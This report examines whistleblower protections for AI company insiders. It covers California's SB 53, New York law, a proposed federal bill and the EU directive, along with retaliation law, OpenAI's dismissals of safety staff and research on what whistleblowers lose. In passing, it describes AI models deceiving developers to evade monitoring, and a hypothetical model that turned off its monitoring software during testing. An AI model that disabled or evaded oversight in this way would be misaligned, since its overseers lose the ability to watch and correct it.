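California was the first state to pass whistleblower protections specifically for employees of frontier AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

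SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Someone on a safety team clearly qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have.

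Covered employees may report a violation of SB 53's own transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of these ways:

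- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

If a tester expects a model to help someone poison 30 people, the expected harm is below the threshold. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot is not on the list, however many people it harms. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends leaving out the list and protecting reports of a serious danger whatever its cause. The argument is persuasive for a new technology, because lawmakers can list only the disasters they have thought of.

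A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. This list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, the agency to which companies must report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests, so a competitor cannot use one to get copies.

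Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and show the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. This goes further than most voluntary policies that companies have published. But safety teams can be small, and if only four people saw a test result, managers will have few people to suspect when someone reports it anonymously.

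People who sue for retaliation under SB 53 can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and they can recover their legal fees if they win. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages and for setting no proper deadline for suing. It predicts that employees and companies will spend a lot of money arguing about what the law means.

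### The late amendments to SB 53

An earlier version of the bill was broader and would have protected both employees and contractors who reported risks or breaches of the rules, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly (2025). Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

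Legislators amended California's AI bill, and the final law left out contractors and most employees. Winshell (2025) investigated the changes for the San Francisco Public Press in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Just after the bill passed, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the late amendments. When the newspaper asked who had been involved, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

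Legislative files showed that opponents had strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions, but the newspaper received no records of direct communication with Wiener. Industry pressure is the obvious explanation for the changes, though nobody has documented who asked for which one. Wiener also had a reason to compromise, because Newsom had vetoed his previous AI safety bill in 2024.

SB 53 may help ordinary staff more than its whistleblower provisions alone do, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that ignores its framework is therefore breaking state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of state law. An engineer outside the safety team would be better protected reporting that the company skipped a test its framework requires than reporting that the model could kill people, even if the second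 claim is more important.

### New York and other states

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader than either California law. Since 2022 it has covered current and former employees and self-employed contractors. They may report to a supervisor or a public body anything their employer does that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before they go to the government, with exceptions including imminent dangers and cases where the employer might destroy evidence.

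Someone who wins can get their job back with back pay, and recover punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously. State employment law generally depends on where a person works, so a researcher in a company's New York office may have protection that a colleague on the same project in San Francisco lacks.

Ganz and Koch write that only a few states protect reports of danger as well as reports of illegality. Illinois, where few frontier AI researchers work, became one of these states in January 2025, when an amendment to its Whistleblower Act took effect.

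Congress might also override some state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A ban on state AI laws would threaten SB 53 more than section 740 or section 1102.5, which are employment laws that do not mention AI. But if the ban suspended SB 53's safety rules, section 1102.5 would no longer protect employees who report violations of those rules.

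### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give insiders the same federal protection wherever in the country they work. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, the House version, introduced the same day, had one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors.

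The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They may report to a manager, someone else in the company with authority to act, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress.

Employees may report a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. An employee who found a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a badly protected server could therefore report it without identifying a law the company had broken. Employees may also report any violation of federal law connected with AI. If AI poses a danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, and the danger is substantial and specific, they may report a company's "failure to appropriately respond".

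Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, only that they acted in good faith. The bill's own test is slightly stricter because it covers only what a person "reasonably believes", so an honest but unreasonable fear would not qualify.

Under the bill, someone punished for a report could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department had not decided within 180 days, sue the employer before a jury in federal court. The bill provides for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Employees could not sign these rights away.

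The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows it still in the Senate committee that received it in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that the Senate had not voted on it but could take it up later. In early December 2026 there was no sign that either version had become law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

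### Proposed changes to the federal bill

Gitau and colleagues support the bill, but in July 2026 they proposed a long list of changes. The most important would remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". Those words mean that an employee who reports a serious danger would also have to argue that the company had handled it badly, although people often describe the bill as protecting anyone who reports such a danger. A company could call two meetings and a memo an appropriate response. Without the phrase, the bill would use the standard that has applied to federal employees for decades.

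They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Otherwise, a researcher who told a regulator that a company had broken SB 53 might have no claim under the federal act, because no federal law would be involved.

Gitau and colleagues would also protect anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public model under a written agreement. This change concerns evaluators at independent testing organisations, which often test models under an unpaid partnership with the company that built them. These evaluators are neither employees nor contractors of that company, so the bill as written would not protect them from retaliation by it. The bill might stop a testing organisation from dismissing an evaluator who went to a regulator, but it would not stop the AI company from cutting off the organisation's access.

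The bill provides double back pay but does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. For a year without work, double back pay would be $480,000 to $620,000 if a court excluded equity and about $1.1 million if it included it. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares.

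Many AI researchers are not American citizens and need an employer to sponsor their visa. Dismissal can force them to leave the country long before a court decides whether it was lawful. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these researchers stay and work for up to two years at a time while a complaint is pending, if they can credibly show retaliation. I think this would help them more than back pay.

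The remaining proposals include protection for some public disclosures, a ban on contracts that discourage protected reports, and fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $500 million per act. Executives would take such a fine seriously, but it would also give the industry a strong reason to fight the bill, which has so far attracted support from both parties.

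### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive dates from 2019 and covers nearly everyone who learns of a breach through work, including former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, volunteers, and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers. It would therefore cover many of the outside evaluators whom the American bill leaves out.

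Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, people can report inside the company or go directly to an authority. Ganz and Koch note that the directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Each member country writes its own law to carry out the directive, so the remedies differ, but they must include compensation for retaliation. An employer cannot use an NDA to get around these rights.

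The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can use it in any official EU language and stay anonymous even when answering follow-up questions. For the tool's first eight months, however, the directive did not protect people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act.

The directive protects reports about breaches of rules, so it also leaves out reports about dangers that break no rule. This gap is smaller than in most American states, because the AI Act's rules are broad. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and guard against theft. A serious danger may well mean that a company has broken one of these rules.

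The Act is weaker on models used only inside the company, because it mainly regulates models placed on the EU market and its preamble leaves out some purely internal uses. Protection also depends on where the employee works. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but a European court would probably not help her if she lost her job in California.

### A lawful danger under each law

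Suppose a company in San Francisco gives an unreleased model wide access to the company's code and servers. Managers know that the model sometimes turned off the software that monitors it during testing, but they consider the risk acceptable. They have broken no law and have followed the company's published safety framework.

In a hypothetical case, a staff engineer who maintains the servers and a self-employed evaluator hired to test the model each report a concern to a manager and then to the state attorney general. The company dismisses the engineer and ends the evaluator's contract. The table shows whether each worker would have a claim under the laws it covers, with the place of work changed where necessary for a law to apply.

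| Law | Staff engineer | Contracted evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No, because she reported no violation of law | No, because he is a contractor |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | No, because nobody deceived investors | No, for the same reason |
| Federal contractor law | Possibly, for the report to her manager, if the company has federal contracts | Doubtful, because he is self-employed |
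| California SB 53 | No, because managing risk is not her job | No, because he is not an employee |
| New York Labor Law 740, if they worked in New York | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passed it | Yes, if she reasonably believed that the company's response was inadequate | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU directive, if they worked in the EU | Only if she had reason to think that the internal use broke the AI Act | The same |

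In California, where most such reports would probably come from, neither has a good claim under state law. The engineer would have one under section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed that the company had broken its framework, even if she was wrong. If she worked on the safety team, she would be a covered employee under SB 53, but she would still need reasonable cause to believe that the disabled monitoring could lead to a disaster on the scale the statute requires.

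New York's law would protect both of them much better. But if the evaluator worked for a separate testing organisation, even that law probably wouldn't protect him, because section 740 covers reports about a person's own employer.

Even if a law protected both of them, the attorney general could not do anything about the model if its deployment were lawful, because there would be no violation to prosecute. Ganz and Koch write that an agency with the power to act on reports is as important as protection for the people who make them. Without such an agency, the main benefit of a report like this is that someone in government knows about the danger and can ask for a new law.

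### Arguments against broad protection

Companies have reasonable objections to protecting everyone who reports a danger. One is that a report may reveal trade secrets. To explain how a model got past the company's monitoring software, an employee may have to explain how the software works. The company then depends on a government agency to keep that information safe, and agencies get hacked too.

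Supporters can answer that regulators are not competitors, and that Congress has already accepted some of this risk. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like the whistleblower laws, this immunity does not mention dangers that break no law. An employee who reported such a danger could win her job back under New York's law and still have to defend against a trade secrets lawsuit. Lawmakers who want people to report lawful dangers would also need to extend the immunity.

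Another objection is that employees who expect to be fired for poor work will report a vague danger first and then call the firing retaliation. Defending such a case is expensive even for an employer that wins, and the prospect of double back pay gives employees more reason to bring a weak case.

Requiring a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific" danger excludes some of these claims. Employers can also still dismiss people for genuinely poor work, though how hard that is to prove depends on each law's burden of proof.

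I find it harder to answer the objection that experts disagree about which dangers are real. Under a reasonable-belief standard, the law might protect people on both sides of such a disagreement. The company would then have to keep employing someone who had told a regulator that its main product was dangerous, even if most of the staff disagreed. But the regulator would not have to agree with the report either. A mistaken report takes up some of the company's time and embarrasses it, but far more harm could result if nobody dared to make a correct one.

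Broad protection could also make companies more secretive. If the law protects any engineer who takes a test result to a member of Congress, executives may show test results to fewer engineers. Protecting internal reports reduces this risk, because employees who feel safe telling a manager have less reason to report outside the company.

Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective" and cite research finding that whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits exposed 16.5%. This is good evidence that insiders notice things auditors miss, but weaker evidence for protecting reports of dangers that break no law, because an investigator can check whether a company's accounts are false much more easily than whether a model will escape.

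California may provide better evidence from January 2027, when the state's attorney general must start publishing an annual anonymized summary of the reports that covered employees have made under SB 53. Many weak complaints would strengthen the case against broader laws, but very few complaints may only mean that SB 53 covers very few people.

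## Dismissal after raising concerns, and why retaliation is hard to prove

An employee covered by one of these laws still has to prove that the company punished her because of her report. Companies almost never admit that. They give another reason, such as poor work or a broken rule, and sometimes they are telling the truth. A stated reason that hides the real one is called a pretext, and many retaliation cases depend on whether a judge or jury believes the company's explanation.

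### Four things to prove

The wording varies between statutes, but a dismissed insider generally has to show that she made a protected disclosure, that her employer knew about it, that she suffered harm, and that the disclosure helped cause it.

Losing a job obviously counts as harm, but it can be harder to show that the company knew who raised the concern. An employee who reports anonymously is less likely to suffer retaliation. If the company dismisses her anyway, though, it can say it did not know who sent the report, and she would then need evidence that her managers had guessed.

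Most of the dispute is over why the employee was dismissed, and the law has two main tests for this. Under the "but-for" test, the employee must show that she would have kept her job if she had said nothing. The US Supreme Court adopted this test in 2013 for workers who say their employer punished them for complaining about discrimination. Her report doesn't have to be the only cause, but an employee who also broke a rule will struggle to prove her case, because the company might have dismissed her for that alone.

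Under the "contributing factor" test, an employee only has to show that the report played some part in the employer's decision. Sarbanes-Oxley and California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 all use this test. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Trevor Murray, a former strategist at the bank UBS, holding that employees suing under Sarbanes-Oxley do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

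### Who has to prove what under SB 53

A lawsuit under SB 53 has two stages. First, the employee must prove that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. If she succeeds, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons independent of the report. Courts don't put a number on this standard, but 75% can serve as an illustration.

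Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that an employee's report influenced the decision to dismiss her, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Under a but-for test she loses, because there is only a 40% chance that the report made the difference. Under SB 53 she wins, because a 60% chance that the report influenced the decision is enough for the first stage, and the company needs to show more than a 60% chance at the second.

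Courts have often used a different method, developed for discrimination cases, in which the employer only has to state a lawful reason and the employee must then prove that it is a pretext. The California Supreme Court rejected this method for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mistint slow-selling paint so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported the scheme, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor sales. The court held that he did not have to prove the poor sales were a pretext, since an employer can have a genuine reason and still retaliate. The burden of proof in SB 53 is worded almost the same as the rule the court was interpreting.

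### Arguing about the real reason

In practice employees still attack the company's stated reason for dismissing them, because a jury that thinks the company lied will wonder what it was hiding. Suppose an engineer tells her manager that the company skipped a required safety test, and two weeks later it dismisses her for copying files to her own laptop. Her lawyer would point to the timing and ask whether colleagues who copied files kept their jobs, whether the company dismissed her without its usual warnings, and whether its explanation has changed since.

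The company would defend itself with its own records. If it began checking for copied files before she spoke to her manager, the timing may be a coincidence. Her colleagues may have copied only harmless files, and the executive who dismissed her may never have heard about the skipped test. If the company honestly but wrongly believed that she had stolen secrets, its treatment of her was unfair but not retaliatory.

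She may also have copied the files to prove that the company skipped the test. AI insiders are especially likely to face this problem because evidence of a danger is usually confidential, and collecting it can break a rule that the company has good reasons to enforce.

Most of the documents that would settle these questions belong to the company. A lawsuit can force it to hand them over, but many disputes end before that point, and employees who agreed to arbitration usually have less access to documents.

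### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He had written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he had shared the memo with the board.

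*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises a podcast interview in which Aschenbrenner described what followed. He said that human resources staff gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. He also said that someone told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned.

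The main official reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a leak. About six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive first. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

If his account is accurate, he had unusually direct evidence, because his employer told him that the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. That admission would establish even but-for causation. But the account comes only from him, and the memo may not have been a protected disclosure. SB 53 did not exist yet, and section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law. Poor security against spies often doesn't break any law.

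In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, telling her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She said the allegation was false. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and doubted that the company could keep sexual content away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised at work.

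To judge between them, an outsider would need to know when the complaint against her arose and how OpenAI had handled similar ones. Companies have to take such complaints seriously, and they can hardly publish the evidence without exposing the person who complained. This confidentiality prevents a company that acted properly from showing that it did, and would also help a company that had something to hide.

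### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Neither side publicly disputes the dismissals or what their jobs were. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The three wrote that she coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety can catch up. Supporters of a slowdown used the term in the July 2026 staff letter.

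OpenAI had let two outside organisations examine internal records as part of the Hugging Face investigation: METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) notes that they had six days. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the work. The evaluators published their findings on 26 August and described their investigation as brief. When members of Congress asked OpenAI about the break-in, it referred them to these assessments, according to a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat.

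The dismissals came just after OpenAI promised outsiders more access. On 29 September its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord on AI, which President Trump called "morally binding". One of its four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and two co-authors accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so.

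In principle, a company can give evaluators access on agreed terms and still forbid its staff to send them other material privately. Outsiders don't know whether the three did that.

### The reasons they heard and the reasons OpenAI published

The three described their dismissals on X on 8 October and published a joint letter. The table gives their side.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, as the researcher recalls it | The researcher's answer |
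|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared secrets, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said or done wrong |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access from earlier recruiting work, had asked IT to remove it, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

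Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He received nothing in writing. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and predicted that OpenAI would not put specific concerns to them in writing. He said they were really dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

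Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three sent their four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They urged OpenAI to make sure its models could still be monitored, to let outside evaluators work inside the company as promised, and to preserve open discussion. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. They also denied having told The Information, a technology publication, about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor. OpenAI had not publicly accused them of this, but they were responding to stories they said were circulating among its staff.

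OpenAI's first public explanation was that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it wrote on X that it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

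OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluation group. It also gave NPR an internal memo that an unnamed research leader had shared with staff on 7 October, the day before the three went public. The leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

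OpenAI has not publicly named a document or message that any of the fired researchers wrongly shared. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. Either could be a valuable trade secret. A model's design can also affect safety, because it partly determines whether people can follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI had another reason to worry about leaks because one of its engineers had been accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

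### The Signal chats and the official inquiries

The outside expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The three maintain that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

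Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people who work on security use them routinely. But a company investigating a serious incident may reasonably want its staff to keep records of what they tell outsiders. Redwood was one of the two organisations that OpenAI had let in, so some of the three's conversations with Greenblatt may have been part of their jobs. If the messages are gone, OpenAI and the three may both be unable to prove whether secrets were shared.

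On 29 October Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's firing of three employees they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI could fire them for it. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot force a company to reply.

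Two investigations of OpenAI began around the time of the dismissals. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models, and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither is known to cover the dismissals. No lawsuit by the three and no settlement was publicly known as of early December 2026.

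### Would the three have a case?

They could easily show harm, because they lost their jobs, but they would have much more trouble showing that they made a protected disclosure. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that would protect sharing information with an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not conclude that OpenAI was right to fire them, because he did not know what they had shared.

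A claim would therefore need an earlier report to a manager or a public authority about a violation of law or a danger that SB 53 covers. None of the three has publicly described reporting to a government, so their internal work is a more likely basis for a claim. Balesni worked with senior executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable, but arguing for a policy is not enough. He and Korbak also investigated a break-in that may well have involved violations of law. Section 1102.5 protects reports that employees make as part of their jobs, so a finding they passed to a manager could qualify, but no such finding by either of them is public.

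Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak oversight of model testing. Nothing public identifies either employee as one of the three who were dismissed, so the warning can't be assumed to be the protected disclosure. The joint letter can't be the protected disclosure either, because the three wrote it after OpenAI had dismissed them.

Executives knew about some of what the three were doing, since they had assigned Korbak to deal with METR and Balesni had worked with them directly. That would help show the employer's knowledge only if this work included a protected report.

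The best evidence the three have that OpenAI dismissed Balesni and Korbak over their safety work is that the two say they were told, when they lost their jobs, that they had talked too much, or in the wrong way, to outside organisations. The law doesn't protect those conversations, so if they were the whole reason for the dismissals, OpenAI probably did not break these laws. The three would also need evidence that a protected report influenced the decision.

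They could still argue that OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext, because it gave Korbak no written reason, told him that the problem was METR, and later said publicly that the problem went further. OpenAI could answer that all its statements describe mishandling sensitive information, and that it added detail as people asked. One early statement, which Nolan quotes, mentioned both "accessing and handling" this information, which would fit Wang's case as well as the other two.

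It is also odd that three colleagues lost their jobs at the same time, one of them for a seemingly different reason. A single investigation may have uncovered separate violations, or OpenAI may have decided to dismiss all three and then looked for grounds. Internal records would help show which, especially those of when the investigation began and who asked for it.

If the three researchers could show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 would require OpenAI to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI would have to show what each of them did, not just refer generally to trust, and preferably show that it had dismissed other people for the same thing. The missing messages could then weaken OpenAI's case more than the researchers'.

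### Are colleagues now afraid to speak?

Punishing some people can make others keep quiet, which is known as a chilling effect. The three wrote that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI had talked about them, had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang said people at the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them. She thought the message to staff was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, without learning why.

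The three know many people at OpenAI, so their impression is some evidence. But they are in a dispute with the company, and they were describing the first week after a shock. Forlini reports that staff were debating the dismissals inside OpenAI, which suggests that at least some still felt able to talk. The research leader's memo also endorsed the letter's recommendations, although a frightened employee might wait to see what happens to the next person who makes similar ones.

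Complaints of this kind predate the October dismissals. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Daniel Kokotajlo saw a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He blamed the communications and lobbying teams' growing influence over what staff could publish. If he was right, there was already some caution among staff, so not all of today's silence is due to what happened to Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

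Nobody has published a measurement of whether OpenAI's staff spoke less freely after the dismissals. OpenAI could compare how many safety concerns staff raised, or how often they contacted METR, before and after October. A drop might only mean that there were fewer problems, though. AIWI's follow-up survey might help if enough OpenAI staff answer it, but its earlier survey did not measure how freely they spoke before the dismissals, so there may be no baseline.

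Even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees. Even if the three people OpenAI fired did leak secrets, the company has not said which of their actions broke its rules. A researcher who has to talk to METR therefore can't tell which conversations are safe, and may say less to avoid trouble. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect former employees' privacy and avoid a lawsuit. It could still tell its staff, without discussing anyone's case, what they may share with outside evaluators, through which channels, and whether they may use disappearing messages.

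## The personal and social costs of speaking out

Dismissal is the most visible harm that whistleblowers face. They can also lose the goodwill of their colleagues and years of their lives to the dispute, which a court cannot restore even if it awards back pay. Most of the evidence about these harms comes from other industries, because AI has had too few whistleblowers to study.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

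*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines who has blown the whistle elsewhere and what happened to them, to help governments design an office that takes tips about AI companies. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

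The typical whistleblower was a man in his forties with a mid-level or executive job in an organisation of more than 10,000 people. At least half had a postgraduate degree. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third bore a grudge.

Half of the 30 first told someone inside the organisation, and the other half went straight to outsiders. By their last attempt, at least 83% were talking to outsiders. Most made their first report within a year of discovering the problem.

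Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker give ranges because some cases were unclear from the sources, and the lower figure includes only the clear ones. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four people received death threats.

Speaking out damaged the careers of 43–57% of the whistleblowers, made little difference to 23–40% and helped 17–30%. Beri and Baker's example of someone it helped is Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement after she exposed Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility that couldn't fire her because she never worked there.

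### Lost income and legal fees

In *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny and Fotaki tried to estimate the cost of whistleblowing. Between 2016 and 2018 they interviewed 58 whistleblowers and surveyed 92, most of them American or British. They recruited mainly through advocacy groups and included only people who had left their role because of a disclosure.

Of the 60 people who gave their earnings before and after speaking out, 40 earned less afterwards, nine earned the same and 11 earned more. Those who spent time out of work did so for three and a half years on average.

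The whistleblowers' expenses also rose. Of the 40 people who estimated their legal costs, 23 had spent more than £10,000 and two had spent more than £1 million. Kenny and Fotaki then added lost pay, health care and retraining, which brought the average total to £216,987 per person. A few very large losses raise that average, and 58% of the people surveyed did not report costs above £100,000.

Disputes also take time that people could have spent looking for work, and one interviewee called whistleblowing "an unpaid job". Of the 61 people who estimated how many hours they had spent on their disclosure, 24 said more than 1,000, which is about half a year of full-time work.

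A larger study found milder effects. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined people who sued under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. It matched 86 whistleblowers with colleagues in similar jobs at the same companies. Afterwards the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year.

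But Dey and colleagues had no data on individual earnings, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would appear to have lost nothing, so the real loss could be much larger than they estimated.

They also estimate that a whistleblower's expected reward was about $140,000, based on an 18.5% chance of a settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share for the whistleblower. More than four in five received nothing, and the rest received about $760,000 on average, typically after four years. An AI insider who reports a danger that breaks no law can't expect even that chance, because the government would have no money to recover.

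Staff at frontier AI companies start with much higher pay than the whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' sample, who earned an average of $75,000 a year before the lawsuits. An engineer on Anthropic's median pay of about $557,000 who moved to a non-profit paying $200,000 would lose 64% of her income but still earn more than twice that average. She would be unlikely to end up like one of Kenny and Fotaki's interviewees, who at 53 had lost everything and was staying with her parents.

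AI insiders are less likely than most whistleblowers to fall into poverty, and more of them can afford a lawyer. But they also have unusually large sums to give up, even if the company never threatens their equity. Beri and Baker mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

### Careers afterwards

The most quoted figure on what happens to whistleblowers' careers is based on only 17 people. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to work out who had exposed it. They looked closely at 27 employees, 10 of whom had hidden their identity. Of the 17 whose names were public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

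Many whistleblowers said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town. The lawyer for James Bingham, who blew the whistle at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

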